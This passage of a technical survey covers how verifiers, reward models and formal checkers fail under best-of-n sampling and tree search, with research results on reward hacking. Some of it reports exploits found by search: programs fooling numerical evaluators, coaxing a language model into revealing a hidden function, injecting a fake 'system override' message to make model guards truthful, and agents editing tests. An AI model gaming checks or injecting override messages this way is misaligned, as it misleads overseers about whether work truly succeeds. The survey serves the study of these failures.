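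Labels from another language model are a poor substitute for true labels. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, its labels can at most halve the number of true labels needed. Gorbett and colleagues checked for shared errors without labels by giving judges both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Two judges that accept both statements certainly share an error. The rate at which this happens is only a lower bound on the rate of shared errors, since two judges that consistently choose the false statement pass the check.

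The audit should also compare the verifier's selections with majority voting and with the verifier's own answers to the same questions. In video reasoning, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that verification didn't help, and sometimes hurt, where majority voting had already reached the best accuracy the candidate pool allowed. In other cases, the verifier did better by answering the question itself than by choosing among candidates. The audit should be repeated whenever the generator changes, because a stronger generator's wrong answers may pass the same check more often.

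### What archives of failures can certify

A random sample will usually miss rare exploits. Three hundred unaided responses have only a 3% chance of including the flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Stress tests search for such failures deliberately. Quality-diversity search looks for many different kinds by dividing possible attacks into cells and keeping the worst attack found in each.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) applied this to PRMs. Its attacks edited a correct solution so that the answer became wrong, and it measured severity as the resulting rise in the verifier's score. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. It shows which attacks work and provides examples for retraining and a fixed set of tests to repeat afterwards.

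An audit supports only limited guarantees. If developers have repaired a share ρ of the cells, and have valid proof that no attack in those cells exceeds severity ε, then at most 1 − ρ of all cells can exceed ε. This also bounds the average severity if severity in the other cells is limited, but it does not bound the severity of the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin showed this on a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. With 96% of the cells repaired, their formula bounded the average at about 0.04, but the worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.62. Optimization is likely to find that cell if the generator can produce attacks in it.

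A worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between attacks. If audited attacks have severity at most ε, every possible attack lies within distance r of an audited one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack's severity can exceed ε + Lr. Shihab and Afrin had no such measure for edits in ordinary language, and two edits in the same cell may differ greatly in meaning. Finding one attack in a cell also doesn't show that it is the worst one there. The search method made little difference, though random and exhaustive search found exploits in more cells than quality-diversity search did with the same budget.

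### Exact checkers

For mathematics and some software, a proof assistant can replace the verifier. In Lean, people or models write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels, which can recheck each other's results. A sound kernel has f = 0 for the formal statement, so the precision ceiling is 100% even if only one attempt in a million is correct. More samples then cost money but can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

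This guarantee doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what it was supposed to mean. Suppose someone formalizes the fraction problem by asking for a number x and a proof that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and declares everything a natural number. Lean's division on natural numbers rounds down, so 2/5 becomes 0. The wrong answer 7 now has a valid proof, because 7/14 also becomes 0.

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an error in a project on the prime number theorem. AlphaProof, an AI prover, quickly proved an inequality for the project, but the formal statement used natural-number division instead of real division, so the exponent in n^(3/2) was rounded down to 1. Tao had not reviewed the machine-written statement closely enough, and he remarks that an AI tool may not detect when a lemma is suspiciously easy. He expected later parts of the project to expose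 the mistake because they had to use the lemma.

Such faults are common in published test sets. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The versions overlap, so these counts aren't error rates. Some faults made a problem trivial and others made it impossible, so they can raise or lower a prover's score.

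Weak statements are harder to spot than false ones. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) discloses twenty entries that prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In eleven, the definitions already include the conclusion, so the proof only has to extract it. If a system writes its own statements and gets credit for every proof that passes, selection should favour such statements.

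The software around the kernel can also let errors through. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug could make one command report success even though the theorem had not been properly checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to it. A solver can also "prove" anything that the file already assumes as an axiom. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes the usual conditions for trusting an important machine-checked proof. The statement must match a trusted version, the code must build cleanly, the proof must establish exactly the target theorem, and an independent kernel must accept it.

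Programs can check everything on that list except whether the trusted version matches what its author meant. *ProofVMM* cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a translation preserves meaning. *M2F* (2026), a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean, relies on a human expert to compare each target statement with its source, because model reviewers may share the translator's mistakes. Checking a single important theorem this way means carefully reading its statement and definitions. For a collection of thousands, a reviewer can check a sample of the statements, using the sample sizes given above for answers.

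## Best-of-n sampling: deciding how many samples to draw

Drawing more samples can make best-of-n less accurate. In an early case, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems and a verifier of the same size to rank them. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. The researchers attributed the fall to larger searches eventually finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The generator had not been trained to exploit this verifier, so these were ordinary samples, and searching through more of them turned up more of the verifier's mistakes.

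Cobbe and colleagues usually drew 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit. That number suits their generator and verifier, but with others the best n could be three or several thousand, depending mainly on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the winner's curse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, so the winner has usually overestimated it and pays too much.

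The same effect occurs in best-of-n. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good, and the verifier scores each at its true quality plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier selects the answer with the largest error, which averages 1.77. With 100 answers the average is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. So even a verifier with no overall bias overrates the answers it selects, and does so more as n grows.

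The user loses nothing in this example, because all the answers were equally good. Now suppose true quality also varies, with standard deviation 1 and independently of the error. The winner of sixteen then scores 2.5 above the average answer, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. The winner of 1,000 scores 4.6 above average, again half from quality and half from error. As the number of samples grows, the score becomes more inflated but the answers keep getting better, so the winner's curse alone doesn't make quality decline.

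The shape of the error distribution matters more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a simulation of this kind with n up to 65,536, in which true quality varied twice as much as the error in most runs. True quality kept rising with n when the errors were normally distributed, but with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, it could rise and then fall back towards the average. With the most extreme error distribution, selection never significantly improved true quality.

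### Plateau or decline

A system that returns a random accepted answer can't over-optimize on a single question. Its accuracy levels off at the precision ceiling, as the success formula in the previous section shows. With highest-score selection, the accuracy limit depends only on the top of the score range, as the ROC curve showed. Iyengar expresses this limit as the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores, which can be above the ordinary precision ceiling or far below it.

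In the following example, the generator is right half the time. Scores for right answers have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers have mean 0. The columns differ only in how widely the scores for wrong answers vary.

| n | Accuracy if wrong answers' scores have standard deviation 1 | Accuracy if they have standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% |
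| 16 | 98% | 67% |
| 64 | over 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 9% |

With equal spread, each additional point multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 7.4. The highest-scoring answers are therefore almost always right, and drawing more samples never lowers accuracy. With the wider spread, the odds rise up to a score of about 2.7 and then fall. Above 4.6, an answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Fewer than 1% of answers score that high, but best-of-64 often returns one.

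The second verifier would pass a casual check, because a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the same condition for normally distributed scores, where a decline can occur when the scores of wrong answers have the larger variance. More generally, the ROC analysis showed that a decline requires wrong answers to make up a larger share of the answers in some high score range than in a lower one. Noise with the same distribution for right and wrong answers can have this effect if it is heavy-tailed but not if it is normally distributed, because with heavy tails a very high score is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

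How often real verifiers have this fault depends on their quality. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-8,192 sampling on grade-school maths with a small generator, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. Compared with unselected answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest reward model, OASST, and 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% higher with the other three. Three of the four verifiers were therefore still useful under very strong selection, although accuracy may have been higher at a smaller n.

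*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports little reward hacking in agents, which are models that work through a task in many actions. A selector model chose among candidate actions at each turn. A judge examined all 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests and labelled 17 as reward hacking, such as editing the tests. No best-of-n setting differed significantly from its baseline. This is good evidence against blatant cheating in that system, but the check did not cover ordinary mistakes that pass the tests.

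### What the turning-point theorem proves

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, which they call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that the expected true quality of the returned answer, as a function of n, is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. This is weaker than the name suggests, because it allows quality to improve steadily as n grows, without ever declining.

The theorem makes the following assumptions. Draws are independent, scores never tie, and true quality lies within fixed limits. Ranking all possible answers by score gives each a percentile u between 0 and 1, and only the average true quality at each percentile, r(u), matters. As n grows, best-of-n shifts weight steadily towards high percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether r(u) rises or falls at the bottom and at the top of the score range:

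| True quality as the score percentile rises | Result as n grows | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Improves | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Typically improves, then declines | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Typically declines, then improves | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Declines | Immediate decline |

In the two middle rows, n starts at 1, so the first phase may be missing. For example, if true quality peaks at a low percentile, drawing even a second sample makes the result worse.

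The theorem as stated is also too broad, because it claims to hold for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that answers are right only if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. All n answers lie below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the accuracy of best-of-n is

(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

This rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at about n = 45, and then rises again, passing 61% after more than 900 samples, so it has two turning points. The published proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

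A narrower version does hold. If A(n) is the expected true quality of the returned answer and r(u) is smooth, integration by parts gives

dA/dn = ∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

The factor −ln u is positive, and a larger n only moves weight towards higher percentiles, so the integral changes sign no more often as n grows than r′(u) does as u rises. If true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, accuracy also changes direction at most once as n grows.

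When someone tunes n, a decline in the measurements means that the best n has been passed if the curve has only one turning point, but the decline may be temporary if it has two. In that case, a program that searches for the point where the slope is zero could settle on n = 45, the worst choice in the example.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a small n can be the best choice even when the verifier causes no decline in accuracy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their systems drew programs until one passed the unit tests from HumanEval or MBPP. They judged correctness with much more thorough versions of those tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

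In a typical case of a wrong program being accepted, the program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers.

Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, they were wrong so often that even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. This is because of the precision ceiling. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no number of samples will bring it level with a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

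Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, so their results on the same benchmark can look like opposites. Iyengar reports false positive rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 87%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger fraction of them.

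Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted error a penalty, and each failure to find a passing program a value of 0. They did not penalize computation. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning that the system should not attempt the tasks. For Code Llama and Command models, accepted errors increased more slowly with additional attempts than for other model families, so the best limit was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

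A limit on attempts helps because questions differ in difficulty. Easy questions usually produce an accepted answer within a few attempts. Questions that still have no accepted answer after many attempts are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard question is more likely to be wrong.

The verifier from the previous section accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Half of the questions are easier, with one response in five correct, and half are hard, with one in fifty correct. If accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, an accepted answer is worth having only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c).

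| Cost of an accepted error, c | Chance of being right needed to break even | Best limit on samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 |

With c = 1, the net value per question peaks at 0.19 with nine samples and falls to 0.11 with no limit on the number of samples, although the share of questions answered correctly keeps growing. After nine rejections, the question has an 85% chance of being one of the hard ones, and the next accepted answer would be right slightly less than half the time.

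With c = 4, a system that can't tell the two kinds of question apart should answer none of them. But on the easier questions alone, 83% of accepted answers are right, just above the break-even point. A rough estimate of difficulty would therefore be more useful here than a carefully tuned n.

### Remedies for a decline

**Tuning n on labelled answers.** HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a set of responses with both verifier scores and true scores. It converts the verifier scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the estimated slope of true quality is zero. The labels only have to be collected once. A stronger judge can supply them instead of people, but the chosen n then depends on that judge's errors. HedgeTune also relies on true quality having a single turning point as n increases, so it is safer to look at the whole curve of true quality against n.

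**Soft selection.** Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and a very large λ reproduces ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a verifier whose top 5% of scores they had deliberately made misleading. From about n = 50, the best λ gave 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. However, choosing λ also required true scores, and the fault they introduced was exactly the kind that softer selection avoids.

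Results for robots were less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of verifier error. The paper describes the improvement as modest.

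**Pessimistic selection.** Huang and colleagues start from a limit that applies to every selection method. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the average ratio q/p introduced earlier, calculated for a better system instead of best-of-n. (This differs from coverage in the sense of a sample containing a correct answer.) If the better system returns only correct answers and the generator is right one time in fifty, C is 50. Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary responses. Every selection method has a case in which it falls short of the better system by at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 50 and ε² = 0.001, that is 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator that rarely produces good answers therefore needs a very accurate verifier.

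For best-of-n, their bound on the shortfall has two main terms, both controlled by n. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, because drawing more responses makes it more likely that one is good. The second grows as ε√n, because stronger selection magnifies the verifier's errors. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses n for the search and a separate parameter, β, to limit the selection pressure. It gives weight only to responses that score above a cutoff, and the weight increases linearly with the score above that cutoff.

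If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. A response scoring 0.9 becomes five times as likely as in the generator's own output, and one scoring 1 becomes ten times as likely. Drawing a million samples would not raise that maximum of ten.

With the weak OASST reward model, this method turned the 5.6% loss at 8,192 samples into a 0.9% gain. With the two strongest reward models, it did no better than best-of-n. Those figures used the best β for each case, and finding that β requires labelled data or another source of true scores. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. For such tasks, tuning n probably achieves most of what the more complex method can.

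**Penalizing unusual answers.** In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the generator. Their "caution" score is the reward minus a multiple of the network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses. Training needs prompts and sampled responses but no correctness labels. In use, the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

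They trained the network on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested it on GSM8K, on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was again OASST.

| Test set | Reward model alone: best n, then n = 512 | Reward and penalty: best n, then n = 512 | Penalty alone: best n, then n = 512 |
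|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, accuracy was highest when the system ignored the reward model. This suggests that the reward model was unsuitable for those tasks and that replacing it would make more sense than correcting it.

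Part of the gain seems to come from the answers' format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, while the combined score ranked it 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the response lacked the required answer format. A simple format check could also have rejected it. A penalty for unusual answers might also reject a rare correct approach to a hard problem. The penalty's weight did not need precise tuning. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% accuracy at n = 512.

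Voting may be the remedy that needs the least extra compute when final answers are easy to compare. Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions instead of returning the first. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions and about the top 30 of 3,200. A single overrated solution at the top of the ranking no longer decides the result, but many overrated solutions with the same wrong answer still can.

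### A procedure for choosing n

1. Decide what a right answer is worth, what a wrong one costs, and what each sample costs. If the system may decline to answer, work out the break-even chance c/(1 + c).

2. Collect a pilot set of questions from the intended use. For each one, draw several times as many answers as the largest n under consideration, score them all, and label them. Labels can be limited to the top of the ranking when n is large. With 400 answers to a question, the best of a random 100 is among the top sixteen about 99% of the time.

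3. Calculate the whole accuracy curve from this one sample. Sort the m answers to a question from lowest score to highest. Answer j is the best of a random n with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum of these probabilities over the right answers is the best-of-n accuracy for that question. This gives every n up to m without assuming how many turning points there are.

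4. Average the curves over all questions, and also separately for easy and hard ones. An overall curve that looks flat may combine a rise on easy questions with a fall on hard ones.

5. Pick the smallest n whose net value is within the margin of error of the highest. Then measure its value on questions that played no part in the choice. The highest point of a noisy curve is itself subject to the winner's curse, so its value on the first set is probably too high.

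6. Do not go beyond the largest n that the pilot measured. Iyengar tried to forecast highest-score selection among software patches from small pilots. With the observed upper tail of the scores, the forecast was 5 points too high, and with a normal distribution in its place it was 7 points too low. *Tail Competition* offers a warning sign of oversampling that needs only scores, but its method is designed for verifiers that separate right answers from wrong ones.

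7. If the curve falls, read the wrong answers that win at large n. A shared feature, such as length or a missing answer format, may point to a simple repair of the verifier. After that, compare voting, soft selection and a penalty for unusual answers on the same pilot, with the same number of samples.

An accept-or-reject system also needs a threshold, which should be chosen together with n. For one software agent in Iyengar's data, filtering a single attempt through the verifier lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system rejected correct patches and had no second attempt. The best choice was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The system can also stop at the first accepted answer, since further samples can't improve the expected result. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contests, stopping early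 saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a percentage point. But when accepted errors have serious consequences, those are also the tasks where another attempt is most likely to do harm.

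## Tree search: deciding how wide to search and how far to trust step scores

Step-level beam search requires choosing two numbers, whereas best-of-n requires only one. K is the number of partial answers the search generates at each step, and b is the number it keeps. Below, "width" means b.

With K = 64 and b = 8, each cut keeps eight of the 64 partial answers, and each of those gets eight continuations. For a ten-step solution, the generator writes 640 steps, enough for 64 separate solutions, but the search ends with eight complete ones.

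Lookahead is meant to improve the scores used to choose which candidates to keep. In the version that Snell and colleagues tested, the generator extends each candidate by up to k further steps, and the search keeps or drops the candidate based on the verifier's score at the end of that extension. This takes about k + 1 times as much computation as plain beam search.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can also return to earlier steps. It picks a promising partial answer, adds a step, completes the solution from there and scores the result, then updates the average score of every step along the path. It usually gives a bonus to partial answers with few visits, so it can revisit a step that scored badly once. However, the tree can grow exponentially with depth, so a limited budget often runs out near the top. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts.

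### Two ways for a cut to go wrong

A cut can drop every path that could still succeed, as in the fraction problem when partial answers with 6x − 7 take all the places. This can happen even if the verifier's errors are random, and the risk grows with the number of cuts. If each cut has a 95% chance of keeping at least one viable path, the chance that one survives is about 60% after ten cuts and 21% after thirty.

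Pruning can also favour steps whose form the verifier systematically scores too high, such as lines that end in "this step has been checked". A larger pool gives the search more of these steps to choose from. Keeping more paths may help with random misranking, but it does not correct the systematic error.

### Losing every path that could succeed

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently.

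Yu, Li and Wang fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH-500. They trained two verifiers from each generator's weights. One was an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which predicts whether a partial answer will lead to the right final answer. The other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with automatic step labels. Those labels also come from completing solutions, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate judging correctness from predicting success. They add that the dataset is noisy and lacks some labels, which may be why the PRM did worse.

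They kept K at eight times b and compared the two methods at equal numbers of complete solutions. With one solution each, search was well ahead, leading by over 20 points with the PRM on GSM8K. In that setting, repeated sampling was ahead by the time each method had 16 solutions, and it led by about 5 points at 32. With the OVM on MATH, repeated sampling took the lead at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32.

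Comparing methods at equal numbers of complete solutions favours search, because search generates eight candidates for every step it keeps. Its early lead is therefore partly due to extra computation, and it later fell behind despite generating roughly eight times as much text.

The table shows how many points of coverage search gained or lost compared with repeated sampling, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. "Unfamiliar" means the training data contained no problems of that level.

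| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
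| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, the OVM's loss grows steadily with difficulty, and unfamiliar problems add 6.5 to 8.9 points. For the PRM, unfamiliar problems add only 1 to 2 points to losses that are already large. Raising K while keeping b at 8 did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined the failed OVM searches with K = 64 and b = 8. They completed each partial answer 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the generator produced no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if valid candidates existed but the verifier kept none. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures across models and test sets. They did not repeat this analysis for the PRM.

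Their standard for a valid path is generous. Suppose each of the 64 candidates has a 1% chance of leading to the right answer. With 1,024 completions in total, at least one candidate will almost certainly count as valid, and dropping it will count as a selection failure. Some of the 77–89% may therefore be cases in which even a good verifier had little basis for choosing among the candidates.

Selection failures were most common where few candidates were valid. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, since a random choice of eight from 64 keeps at least one valid path 91% of the time if 16 are valid, 42% if four are, and 12.5% if only one is. However, in a separate test of the first cut, with up to 256 candidates, larger pools contained a valid path for more problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

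These results are more direct evidence of misranking than of verifier hacking, because Yu, Li and Wang checked whether valid paths survived but didn't check whether the winning steps shared a form that the verifier overrated.

Lower coverage doesn't have to mean lower accuracy. If one of 32 independent solutions is correct, a weak verifier may not find it, whereas a search might return eight solutions of which six are correct. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured final-answer accuracy on 23 sets of problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search with four survivors about 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Greedy search, which keeps a single path, was no better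 with 20 candidates per step than with six.

The PRM's scores correlated with final correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the generator's later mistakes can't be fully predicted from a partial solution. Whatever the cause, beam search makes its early cuts on weaker evidence and can't undo them. MCTS had the best average rank among the tree searches in this experiment, and Cinquin and colleagues suggest this is because it used only scores of completed solutions.

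### How many candidates a noisy score can support

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use the winner's curse to derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. They model a single cut with n candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is Δ higher than the others', and the verifier adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to every score.

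The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores benefits from the luckiest of n − 1 errors, which is worth about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The correct candidate has only one error, which averages zero. The wrong candidates' bonus stays below the quality gap as long as

n < 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their searches, each of the b survivors gets b continuations, so n = b² and the maximum useful width b is the square root of this limit on n, rounded down.

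| Δ/σ | Limit on useful candidates | Maximum width | Chance that the correct one scores highest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 87% |

A search with K = 64 and b = 8 would need a Δ/σ of about 2.9. The limit rises very quickly with Δ/σ, so under this model a slightly better verifier supports a much wider search.

Selection can still be far better than chance beyond the limit, which marks the point where the best wrong score overtakes the correct one on average. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, shows this. With Δ/σ = 1, sixteen candidates is far above the limit, but the top-scoring one is still correct 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick from the pool.

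The assumption of one correct candidate matters even more. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates, and scoring errors can raise their scores too. Suppose a quarter of all candidates are correct and Δ/σ is again 1. The top-scoring candidate is then right 45% of the time in a pool of four, 64% in a pool of 16 and 77% in a pool of 64. In this version, accuracy at one cut never declines as the pool grows, because the errors do not meet the tail condition described in the previous section. A real pool may also contain no correct candidate, though this is less likely in a larger pool.

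Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that having several correct candidates makes search safer, and they present their result as a lower limit on the safe width, so it doesn't establish the width at which search starts to do harm. They also treat the errors as independent because the verifier scores each candidate separately. But if the verifier misjudges an opening, the error affects every path that shares it, so many flawed paths can score too high together.

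Their experiment shows more convincingly that the choice of scorer matters. They ran the same beam search with two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is under the generator's own probabilities (lower is better), and the other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. The table gives accuracy at width 1, which involves no selection, and at width 4.

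| Generator | Perplexity | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% to 71.4% (+0.1) | 71.7% to 75.1% (+3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% to 54.3% (−5.4) | 59.2% to 65.4% (+6.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% to 38.5% (−3.9) | 42.3% to 51.2% (+8.9) |

The standard errors range from 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the individual losses under perplexity are uncertain, but the PRM did better at width 4 with all three generators. These results don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a maximum width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the accuracy figures themselves. A single subject at width 4 took about a week on one graphics processor, so they ran no wider searches and did not observe the predicted decline for the PRM.

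### Steps that score well because of their form

Snell and colleagues provided the clearest early example of the other failure, using a PaLM 2 generator on MATH problems. Beam search beat best-of-n with small budgets but often fell behind with larger ones, up to 256 solutions. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by the generator's success rate. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on levels 3 and 4, and no method helped much on level 5.

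Some of the winning outputs ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others consisted of only one or two steps. These outputs are better evidence of verifier hacking than a fall in accuracy alone, because they show what the search was selecting. Snell and colleagues think that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so stronger selection mainly favors irrelevant features that the verifier scores highly. Lookahead usually did worse than the other methods at the same budget, which they attribute partly to the compute used by the extra steps and partly to over-optimization, without separating the two.

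Search did the most harm on easy problems here but on hard ones in Yu, Li and Wang's experiment because the two experiments measured different things. Snell and colleagues scored the final answer. Best-of-n usually gets easy problems right already, so search has little to gain there. On harder problems, finding one correct solution among many samples isn't enough if the verifier can't recognize it. Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage, which gives repeated sampling full credit for that one solution and so makes search look worse on hard problems.

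Searches can also exploit ordinary scoring code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches over programs instead of reasoning steps. A language model rewrites programs that have scored well, an evaluator runs the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Like beam search, it repeatedly selects high-scoring candidates and builds on them.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and describe several exploits:

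- **Numerical integration.** One task asked for a function that made a certain integral large. The evaluator approximated integrals numerically, and the search always ended up with highly irregular functions that reached impossible scores. A simple way this can happen is that a method which samples a function at fixed points treats a needle-thin spike at one of them as a wide block.
- **Conditions checked at isolated points.** Some evaluators tested whether a function was positive only at certain points, which left it free to be negative in between.
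- **A talkative language model.** In a guessing game, programs could put simple questions about a hidden function to a cheap language model. The best programs found wordings that made the model reveal the function.
- **Fake system messages.** In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played guards who had to lie or tell the truth. A logically perfect strategy earned only $83 of a possible $110, because the models misunderstood the questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The search eventually reached $110 by telling the guards that a system override required them to be truthful.

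Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, encountered a similar problem in algebraic geometry. He wanted a function of a singularity's properties that would decrease as a step-by-step procedure simplified the singularity. In early runs, the programs used a counter that rose as the procedure went on, so they could track elapsed time instead of geometry.

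In these cases, the users could repair the evaluator. Bérczi restricted the program's inputs, required identical inputs to give identical outputs, and added harder test cases when programs passed too easily. Georgiev and colleagues limited the cheap model in the guessing game to answering "yes" or "no". For the integration task, they recommend searching only over step functions with fixed step sizes, an approach that had worked for related problems.

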